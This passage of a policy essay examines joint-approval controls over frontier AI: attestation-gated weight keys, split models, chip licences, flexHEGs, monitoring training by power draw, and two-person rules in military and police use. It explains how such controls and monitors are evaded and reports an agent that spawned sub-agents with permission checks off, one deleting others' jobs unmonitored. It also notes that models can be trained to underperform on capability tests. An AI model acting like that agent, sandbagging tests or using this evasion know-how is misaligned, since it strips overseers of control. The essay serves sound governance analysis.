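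As with AISI's hacking exercise, an approval that expired would probably have helped more than a second signature. Approval should also cover the whole configuration: the weights, standing instructions, filters, logging and any tools the model can use. Keyholders could sign a single hash of all these files, and the servers could refuse to run any other combination. Editing one sentence of the instructions would change the hash and require a new approval. This would slow repairs, so a company might let one person tighten a filter but require two to loosen it.

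### Releasing the key only to approved code

In the arrangements described so far, the second person approves access for a colleague, who might then use the weights for another purpose. An alternative is to approve a particular program and release the decryption key only to a chip running that program.

1. The company encrypts the weights, and the keyholders each get a share of the key.
2. Reviewers examine the program that will run the model. If they accept it, they record its hash.
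3. When a protected chip starts, it calculates the hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Engineers call this *remote attestation*.
4. Each keyholder's computer checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it sends its share in a form that only that chip can read.
5. The chip rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer can't read.

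The keyholders don't have to approve each server restart themselves, because their computers can perform the checks automatically. They have to decide again only when somebody wants to run different software. A chief executive who wanted to run a version without logging would have to persuade enough keyholders to approve its hash.

In a 2024 test of Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and barely slowed the largest models they tried. Designing the system and reviewing every program would probably cost a company more than the lost speed.

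But current hardware doesn't fully provide this protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that chip vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by intercepting traffic to the memory, and showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a technician at a cloud company has.

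The manufacturer also effectively becomes an administrator, because anyone who controls the keys that sign its attestations could make an unprotected machine look protected. The keyholders' computers would then send that machine their shares.

### Splitting the model between parties

Another approach is to split a model between organizations so that none of them holds all of it or can use it alone. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed giving each party a different part of a neural network. A network processes information in layers, so one party could run the early layers and send the resulting numbers to another party, which would run the rest.

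The obvious way for one party to cheat is to retrain the missing part of the model. Martic and colleagues tested how much training this would take for someone who had the other part and either the original training data or a simulator of the original task. They used networks that classified photographs and networks that played video games. The game-playing networks were harder to rebuild because the person retraining them had no records of how the original network had behaved. The difficulty depended more on which weights were missing than on how many. If two parties each held half the weights, one might therefore be able to rebuild the model much more easily than the other.

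Those networks were tiny by today's standards, so the experiments can't show how hard it would be to complete a large language model. A party that took part in normal use could also record the numbers it sent and received and use them to train replacement layers that imitate its partner's.

Developers already divide large models among many chips, but the chips are usually close together in one data centre. Language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token must pass through all the model's layers before the next can begin. If communication between two organizations added 50 milliseconds per token, a single conversation could not exceed 20 tokens a second, however fast the chips were. That might be tolerable for ordinary use. Training would be much harder to divide, because the parties would have to exchange far more data.

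### Computing on hidden weights

Cryptographers can give stronger protection by splitting each weight. Suppose that one weight is 7, on the 17-hour clock from the previous section. Ann has 10 and Carol has 14, which add up to 24, or 7 on the clock. They can multiply the weight by an input of 3 without either of them learning it. Ann calculates 10 × 3, which is 30, or 13 on the clock, and Carol calculates 14 × 3, which is 42, or 8. Their answers add up to 21, or 4, which is also what 7 × 3 gives on the clock.

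A whole network needs more than this easy step. As with the simplified signature in the previous section, revealing the answer would give away the secret, so the intermediate results must stay split as well. The next layer then has to multiply one hidden number by another, which requires Ann and Carol to exchange messages. Other operations, such as comparing two hidden numbers, require even more messages. Computing on split numbers in this way is called secure multi-party computation.

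It remains far too slow for the largest models. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) ran a model with 7 billion weights this way and needed about five minutes per token. An ordinary server producing 30 tokens a second would be 9,000 times faster. Later systems have cut the time for models of similar size to less than a minute per token, but at 40 seconds per token they would still be 1,200 times slower than that server. The most powerful models are much larger than the ones tested.

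Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer calculate directly with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Several keyholders could share the key that decrypts the answer. Homomorphic encryption requires less communication than multi-party computation, but its calculations are typically at least thousands of times slower than ordinary ones. Both methods might be practical for a small but sensitive model. Protected hardware is the only one of these options that a company could use today for a frontier model without losing most of the model's speed.

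### Control after the approval

Once keyholders approve opening the weights, they have little control over what happens next. Anthropic's permissions expire, but a copy of the weights made before then remains usable. Protected hardware can prevent copying, but the approved program will still answer questions from anyone permitted to send them, often long after the keyholders made their decision.

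In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. The key worked for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, that model was accessible for about two weeks, though Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody accessed the weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented the unauthorized use.

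A model's answers can also help someone build a substitute by training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in dangerous skills. Thiergart and colleagues describe a related weakness inside protected hardware, where someone could combine several individually authorized operations to extract data. Approving each program separately would not catch such a combination.

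AI agents create a further gap, because a person with access may give them tasks. The August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Someone who had approved the employee's access to the cluster would have had no reason to expect the extra agents.

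Keyholders can keep more control by approving only limited use. They might authorize one program for a week, with a cap on computing time and a log that the user can't edit, and check the log before renewing approval. These limits would apply to an executive's private use of the model as well as an engineer's experiment.

Splitting the model or its weights would let a party withdraw consent at any moment, since the model stops when that party's computers stop. But a party that sees only shares or intermediate numbers can't easily tell a medical question from a plan for a coup. It could shut down all use of the model, but it would need another source of information to know when to do so.

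## Requiring joint approval for training runs

Controls on model weights protect a model that already exists, but joint approval could also be required before anyone trains one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) proposes sharing control of what it calls the "start switch". Manufacturers would modify AI chips to begin a large workload only after every required party has cryptographically signed it. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

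Chips are a natural place for such a lock because nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or a finished model, and only a few companies make advanced chips.

Sastry and colleagues call the shared switch speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. It would stop one reckless developer from endangering everyone, but it would also give each party with a veto enormous power. They note that well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects in other fields. A k-of-n rule would weaken the individual vetoes, but the keyholders as a group would be just as powerful. The paper cites permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent, but like PALs, some of the proposed chip locks do not check how many people agreed to send the code.

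Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale and put joint control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". Nobody had built a prototype, or settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a keyholder doesn't respond.

### Three designs for the lock

The simplest design is a licence that expires. CNAS (2024), a security research institute in Washington, described "operating licenses" that tie a chip's functioning to a key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once it has used up its allowance. The provider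 signs each licence to prevent forgery. A serial number prevents the owner from using a licence twice, and a device number prevents its use on another chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors.

Licensing could also be available soonest. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that the manufacturer might be able to add a licence check to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Tampering with the chip would defeat such a check more easily than one built into the circuits.

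Periodic licences fall short of joint approval in two ways. First, the chip checks a single provider's signature, and O'Gara and colleagues leave the design of a system in which several parties issue licences together to future research. Keyholders could solve this by using a threshold scheme to produce the one signature. The second problem is harder to solve. A licence lets the chip run any workload, so a company with valid licences could train anything it liked.

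*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) focuses on making the check harder to remove. Thousands of small circuits scattered across each chip would each control an essential part of its ordinary work, such as addition or data routing. When the chip powers on, each circuit has an allowance of zero and generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer returns a licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the licence's signature, increases its allowance, subtracts one for every operation it permits, and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

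Someone who stole the chips would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the parts they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again, whereas the cryptographers who lost theirs only had to rerun their election. Petrie recommends backups in different places, and a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft of the keys. But the paper leaves joint approval of the chips' use, and licences for particular workloads, to future work.

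Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor between the chip and the outside world. The second processor could count the chip's operations, encrypt its results so that only approved chips can read them, and block work that breaks a set of rules. One rule might require signatures specific to each large training run. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

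Keyholders could change the rules by jointly signing an update. In the few lines of code Petrie and Aarne give for checking signatures, the processor hashes the update, discards signatures from anyone not on the list, counts only one signature per party, and accepts the update if at least k valid signatures remain. But an update can also change the list of signers or the value of k, so whoever can sign updates is the administrator. If any three of five keyholders could approve an update, three of them could remove the other two from the list. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for more sweeping updates, and changing the list surely counts as one.

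A chip's owner could dodge a new rule by never installing it, so each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. Owners also need some protection from the keyholders. Petrie and colleagues propose a permanent set of minimum permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. Under these permissions, small groups of chips or specially approved models would keep working even if the keyholders refused every licence, but nobody could reliably repair a loophole in a permanent permission.

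Ansari rates licence checks built on existing security features as achievable in the near term. Versions that could resist a hostile state still need research, as do embedded off-switches and flexHEGs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also describes flexHEGs as conceptual, and recommends working on licensing in parallel.

### One run from request to expiry

Suppose a company wants to train a model using 10²⁷ operations, and the run needs approval from three of five keyholders, only one of whom works for the company. The company has 200,000 chips in flexHEG enclosures, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the run will take about 58 days. The numbers are invented, and no existing hardware could do everything described below.

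The company first declares the run, giving the hash of its training code, a description of the data, a list of the chips, the number of operations and the safety tests it will carry out during training. The keyholders read the declaration and ask questions. Two of the four outside keyholders refuse to sign because they think the tests are too weak. The other two sign, as does the company's own keyholder. The chief executive could have ordered the company's keyholder to sign, but the run still needed signatures from two people who work elsewhere.

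The run begins once each enclosure has checked that three different keyholders on its list have signed this declaration. The approval covers the whole run, but each licence lasts only a week, so the 200,000 chips all need new ones every week. If the chips also had Petrie's embedded circuits, at 1,000 per chip, they would need 200 million licences at a time. Nobody can read that many, so software has to issue them for as long as the approval stands. Each keyholder would need to run that software on a separate machine with a separate share of the key, because if the company ran it for all five, it could license itself.

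During the run, the enclosures have to confirm that the chips are doing the declared work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer describe every operation in a standard form as it happens, and that the second processor recalculate a random sample of the operations to catch false descriptions.

Counting the operations is complicated because chips constantly exchange results, so the same work can be counted twice. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and passes it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. In their design, each chip keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work has contributed to its data. When it receives a newer entry, it replaces the old one instead of adding the two together.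 For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

A developer could also try to hide earlier training by loading a half-trained model and calling it data. The enclosures might therefore accept large files only after an auditor has inspected them or after a delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if the chips stopped every run at 10²⁶ operations and delayed outside data by three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting.

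In the fifth week of the imaginary run, a scheduled test shows that the model is far better at hacking than the company predicted. One outside keyholder withdraws approval, and neither of the two who refused at the start will take that person's place. Only two approvals remain, so the keyholders' machines issue no licences for the sixth week, and the chips stop after about 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

Petrie and colleagues consider licence expiry the only reliable off-switch, because the owner controls what reaches the chips and could block an order to stop. The drawback is a delay of up to the length of the licence. In this example, the company could perform another 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations after a keyholder changed their mind. Daily licences would cut that to a seventh, but then a network failure lasting more than a day would halt a legitimate run.

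When the licences expire, the company still has a model that has completed 60% of its training. It can copy the weights to unlocked chips and finish the run there, unless the enclosures encrypted the weights before they left the original chips.

### What keyholders can find out

Keyholders cannot judge a training run if they know only that a company wants 10²⁷ operations, but if they see the code, data and test results, they learn enough to help a competitor. Sastry and colleagues say that AI companies increasingly keep even the amount of computing they use secret. The researchers want strict limits on what keyholders receive, and suggest more research on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company might prove that a run stayed below 10²⁷ operations without disclosing the actual number.

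According to Ansari, the researcher Yonadav Shavit found zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for training runs of this size. Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights and record their hashes. Inspectors could then choose a few stretches of the run and repeat them on computers that both sides trust, to check whether the declared code and data lead from one snapshot to the next.

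Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, combine this with accounting for the chips' time. A data centre would list everything its chips had done, inspectors would check part of the list, and the operator would show that too few unexplained hours remained for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that creating a data centre that rival governments both trust would be hard. They also judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but think that physical access for inspectors could often replace missing technology.

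FlexHEGs could also let an outsider test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the questions. A developer who knew the questions could train the model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues note that researchers have already built a prototype of this kind of testing using the security features of existing chips.

These methods establish facts about a computation, such as which program ran, for how long, and what score the model got. A correct score is little use if the test was poor. The methods also cannot show what someone will do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same whether the searcher intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. They think it may become possible to verify that a developer trained a model to follow a particular constitution, but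 nobody has worked out how. These methods would therefore do little to help a keyholder who worries that the model has a hidden loyalty to the chief executive.

There is no model to test before a training run starts, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) observes that nobody knows what capabilities an AI system will have before it is trained. A single approval at the start would therefore rest on the developer's forecast. Approving the run in stages, with tests in between, would let keyholders base later decisions on test results, but this only helps if they are willing to stop a run that has already cost a great deal of money.

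### Chips without locks

None of this restrains a developer whose chips have no lock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started work in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful for that training 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped to see flexHEGs in data centres by 2027.

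Unlocked chips are spreading. In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began considering them case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Smugglers also move chips, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since 2022.

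Concern about chip smuggling might lead to the development of some of the hardware that joint approval needs. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export. As CSIS describes it, though, the bill concerns chips going abroad, so it would not restrain an American company or president using chips at home.

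Chip owners may also distrust a lock that others control. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the National Security Agency designed with a back door that let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. Critics objected that the chip threatened privacy and found weaknesses in the technology, and it was never widely used. Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG design to be entirely public so that anyone can check it for back doors.

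Until locked chips exist, keyholders might at least detect a run they had not approved. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current recorded during the permitted activities, answering queries and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary queries, usually within about three seconds.

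The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed every window of one kind of disguised training. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault, and there were no extra false alarms to warn an inspector. Keyholders would have to supervise the recording themselves. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. Even a perfect monitor would only alert the keyholders to a run, and somebody would still have to stop it.

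How strong the lock must be depends on whom it is meant to stop. Ansari distinguishes companies, which would mostly attack the software, from well-funded criminal groups and from states, which can open a chip and alter its circuits. Even a state couldn't do that to thousands of chips one at a time, so it would more likely plant a weakness at the factory. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is hardware on which tampering leaves signs that inspectors can find. That could work between two governments that inspect each other, but it does much less to restrain a president whose own officials carry out the inspections, or who can order a manufacturer to supply unlocked chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making them without flexHEGs.

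### Training with less computing, in more places, or later

A rule about large training runs has to define "large", and the definition goes out of date as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose joint approval applies above 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous model currently takes 10²⁷. A developer could train an equally capable model without approval after about two years at the slow rate, or after less than seven months at the fast rate.

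Keyholders could keep lowering the limit, but then they would have to approve more and more ordinary research. Sastry and colleagues argue that as long as more computing keeps producing better models, the best model at any time will still need a very large run, even though matching last year's best no longer does. The lock is therefore more useful against a group seeking exclusive access to the strongest AI than against someone who needs only a fixed level of skill, such as enough to design a biological weapon.

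A developer could also evade the limit by splitting a run among several sites. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. FlexHEGs would detect this if all the chips had them, because the count travels with the data between sites. Cloud companies that each see only their own part of the run would probably miss it.

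Ansari reports that start-ups have trained smaller models, with up to 10 billion weights, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. One project's computers exchanged results only every 38 minutes, which leaves little network traffic for an outsider to notice. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet with participants who may be strangers. A single service still admits each computer and checks that it is running unmodified software. A government could order the service's operators to shut it down, but it would first have to know who and where they were.

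The most serious gap is work done after the main run. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. On the imaginary company's chips, 1% would take about 14 hours. That could be enough to remove a model's refusals or perhaps give it a hidden loyalty, and a rule covering only runs above 10²⁶ operations would not apply. A developer can also get approval for a large model, supposedly for research, and distil it into a smaller one below the limit. Some models also do better when they work on a problem for longer, with no further training.

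A lock on large runs therefore needs a second rule for changes to any model that such a run produces. FlexHEGs could in principle enforce this rule by keeping the weights encrypted and blocking retraining without new signatures. On ordinary hardware, the company would have to rely on its controls over the weights. According to Barnett, a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, so once someone has an unprotected copy, the keyholders' control over large data centres no longer matters much.

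Barnett sorts such losses of control by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could restore confidence in subverted monitoring equipment, but they would have difficulty finding chips that had already spread widely. It would be almost impossible to undo an advance in training methods or prove that every copy of a dangerous model was gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, before they have decided whether to restrict training.

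Barnett aims to keep open the option of halting AI development, which conflicts in one respect with keeping power dispersed. To make chips easier to track, Barnett would limit small buyers' purchases and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres instead. This would make a rule about training runs easier to enforce, but it would also leave most of the machines with a few cloud companies. The keyholders would therefore need to be independent of those companies as well as of the developers who rent from them.

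## Requiring joint approval for military and police use

A military that uses AI weapons makes three kinds of decision about them, and the time available for a second signature ranges from years to less than a minute. Approving a weapon for service takes months or years because engineers have to build and test it. Authorizing an operation, such as a week of patrols along a stretch of front, usually takes hours or days. Authorizing a single use of force can take an hour if a drone is watching a parked truck, but a ship's crew has only 50 seconds before an anti-ship missile arrives if it appears 15 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second.

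Police decisions divide in the same way. A force buys a face recognition system, decides to run it at a particular railway station, and then decides whether to stop each person the system flags.

Joint approval is easiest to require before a weapon enters service, but a coup would use weapons already in service. Officials who approve a robot today can't know who will give it orders in five years.

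### Approving a weapon for service

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three officials must all approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters operational use, three officials must all approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If the military later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, the weapon must go through both rounds of approval again.

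Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects, such as incoming missiles, when attacks are too fast or too numerous
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

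The directive's exemptions for defence make sense when a missile is 50 seconds away. The directive also excludes cyber weapons entirely, which is harder to justify because plotters with exclusive access to a powerful AI could use it to break into military systems.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, so a weapon can go ahead on one person's decision. All these officials answer to the defense secretary and the president, so they are under common control. The directive can stop a branch of the armed forces from rushing a faulty weapon into use, but it offers little protection against a defense secretary or president who wants the weapon.

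The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although War on the Rocks, a defence website, notes that officials and commentators often cite it as if it did. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person might exercise that judgment by assessing an area and deciding to send in a weapon that then operates by itself.

The review may rarely have been used. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or those that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver one of the directive's significant loopholes.

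Congress has since made waivers harder to hide, mostly through the annual defence policy act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how the requirements grew. The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires an unclassified notice to Congress within 30 days of each waiver, giving its reason and expected duration. Congress therefore learns about a waiver afterwards but has no vote on it.

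The directive may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the signatories and exemptions described here are those of the January 2023 text. Later in June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to warn of the risks of a rapid update and ask how the department would reduce them if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement.

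The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would put the review into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This would change who administers the review, and a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a signature, though Basumallik and his co-authors found that the draft does not directly address the waiver. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to AI used for mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That extension could matter more than requiring another signature for each weapon, because a general-purpose model that chooses targets for thousands of machines may not count as a weapon.

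### A supplier's refusal as a second key

The company that makes an AI system could also act as a keyholder by refusing to let the government use it for certain purposes. Anthropic tried this in 2026, after signing a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes.

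When the talks failed, the government moved in February and March to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The restrictions covered the military's own use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Hegseth's public declaration against Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had enough grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further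 challenge. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

The June memorandum applies the government's position to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions lasting up to a year. It is therefore against American policy for a supplier to have a working off-switch, even if its contract allows one.

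The best argument for a supplier's veto is that the supplier is independent of the president, who can dismiss every official who signs under Directive 3000.09 but not the head of a private company. A supplier may also know better than the customer where its model fails. And a promise to use AI only lawfully still permits a lot where the law is old. For example, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy personal information that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

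The objections are serious too. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and they have commercial interests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a customer that can't replicate the technology or easily stop using it. If a chief executive could switch off an army's AI in the middle of a war, an enemy would have a strong reason to bribe or hack the company. The executive could also blackmail the government, and joint authorization is supposed to prevent that kind of private power.

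Suppliers also see little of the use they would be judging. Claude reportedly played some part in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the war with Iran. But Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data from such use.

These objections count heavily against an off-switch that works during a war, but much less against refusing to sell a model for a particular purpose. After a refusal, the government can buy elsewhere or ask Congress to change the law.

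That freedom also makes a refusal a weak second key, because the government needs only one willing supplier. Sah and Stiglitz would call such a market a polyarchy. If each of four suppliers had an independent 90% chance of refusing a wrongful use, the government would find at least one willing supplier 34% of the time, and a government that punishes refusal will lower each supplier's chance of refusing. Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect on legislators than on the Pentagon. Forethought credits the dispute with drawing Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Congress could impose a limit that applies to every supplier.

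### The UN's key and NATO's key in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, NATO aircraft needed the United Nations' consent to bomb targets. In June 1993, the Security Council's Resolution 836 allowed member states to use air power to support UN peacekeepers in and around six "safe areas", in close coordination with the Secretary-General. NATO and the UN implemented this as a "dual key" system. Peacekeepers under attack sent requests for air support through UN commanders to Yasushi Akashi, the civilian representative to whom Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali had delegated much of the decision. NATO's regional commander in Naples held the other key.

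The two organizations faced different risks. NATO's pilots flew back to bases in Italy or to ships, while the UN had thousands of lightly armed soldiers on the ground, many within reach of Bosnian Serb forces.

The need for UN approval prevented or limited several attacks. In March 1994, peacekeepers near Bihać asked for air support, but approval took so long that the aircraft never struck. In April, Akashi turned down NATO's request to bomb Serb forces around Goražde because he believed they were withdrawing. In November, NATO attacked an airfield at Udbina in Serb-held Croatia, but the UN allowed it to hit only the runway and defences, not the aircraft on the ground.

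In May 1995, both organizations approved strikes on an ammunition depot near Pale. Bosnian Serb forces responded by taking more than 300 peacekeepers hostage, which made UN commanders even more reluctant to approve air strikes. In July, Serb forces advanced on Srebrenica, a safe area that a Dutch battalion was supposed to protect. The Dutch repeatedly asked for air support. On the evening of 10 July, General Bernard Janvier, the UN's military commander for the region, did not approve an attack. Two Dutch aircraft finally bombed Serb vehicles the next afternoon, when the town was already falling. Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

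The failure had other causes besides the dual key. The UN had sent far too few troops to defend the town, and in a 1999 report it criticized its own broader reluctance to use air power. A different person with the same key might have approved the attack in time.

Governments kept both keys afterwards but changed who held the UN's, which Boutros-Ghali transferred from Akashi to the military commanders. On 28 August 1995 a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, approved air strikes for the UN, and Admiral Leighton Smith approved them for NATO. The last British peacekeepers had just left Goražde, so the Serbs could no longer take them hostage. The bombing began on 30 August and continued, with a pause, until mid-September. The two commands had agreed beforehand on the kinds of target, so pilots didn't need new UN approval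 for every raid.

Neither organization could order the other's official to consent, so this was a real restraint on the leaders of both. But an enemy could put pressure on whichever keyholder was easier to hurt. The incentives were also lopsided, because UN officials would have to answer for any hostages killed after they approved an attack, while other people suffered most of the consequences if they refused. Anyone choosing keyholders for an AI force should ask what each of them stands to lose by approving and by refusing.

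### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a two-person rule only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

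Requiring two officers to confirm each face match can prevent many wrongful stops. Suppose a camera system scans 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matches one in 10,000, which gives ten false matches. If one officer reviews them and wrongly confirms a tenth, police stop one innocent person a day. If a second officer with the same error rate must also confirm each match, and the two judge independently, police stop one innocent person every ten days.

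But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and the authorities in these areas have the most power over the person identified. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14(5) was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing such requirements, possibly until December 2027.

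The two people may work for the same organization, and one may be the system's operator. A police chief could therefore order both to confirm a match. The explanatory text at the front of the Act adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary delay and that it may be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically.

Article 5 of the Act restrains the chief more. Police must get permission from a court or an independent administrative authority before they use live face recognition in a public place. In urgent cases they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours. The permission covers the operation and comes from someone the chief does not command. An army could combine the two rules by having an outsider approve where and when it uses a system, and having two of its own people confirm each target if there is time.

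### A human in the nuclear decision

American rules on AI and nuclear weapons require a human to take part in a launch but do not require a second person to agree with the president. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The defence act for 2025 states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such decisions, but it sets no penalty.

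A separate framework from 2024 barred national security agencies from using AI to remove the human. In June 2026, a Trump memorandum rescinded the presidential memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance". The prohibition has presumably lapsed, but the statute still stands.

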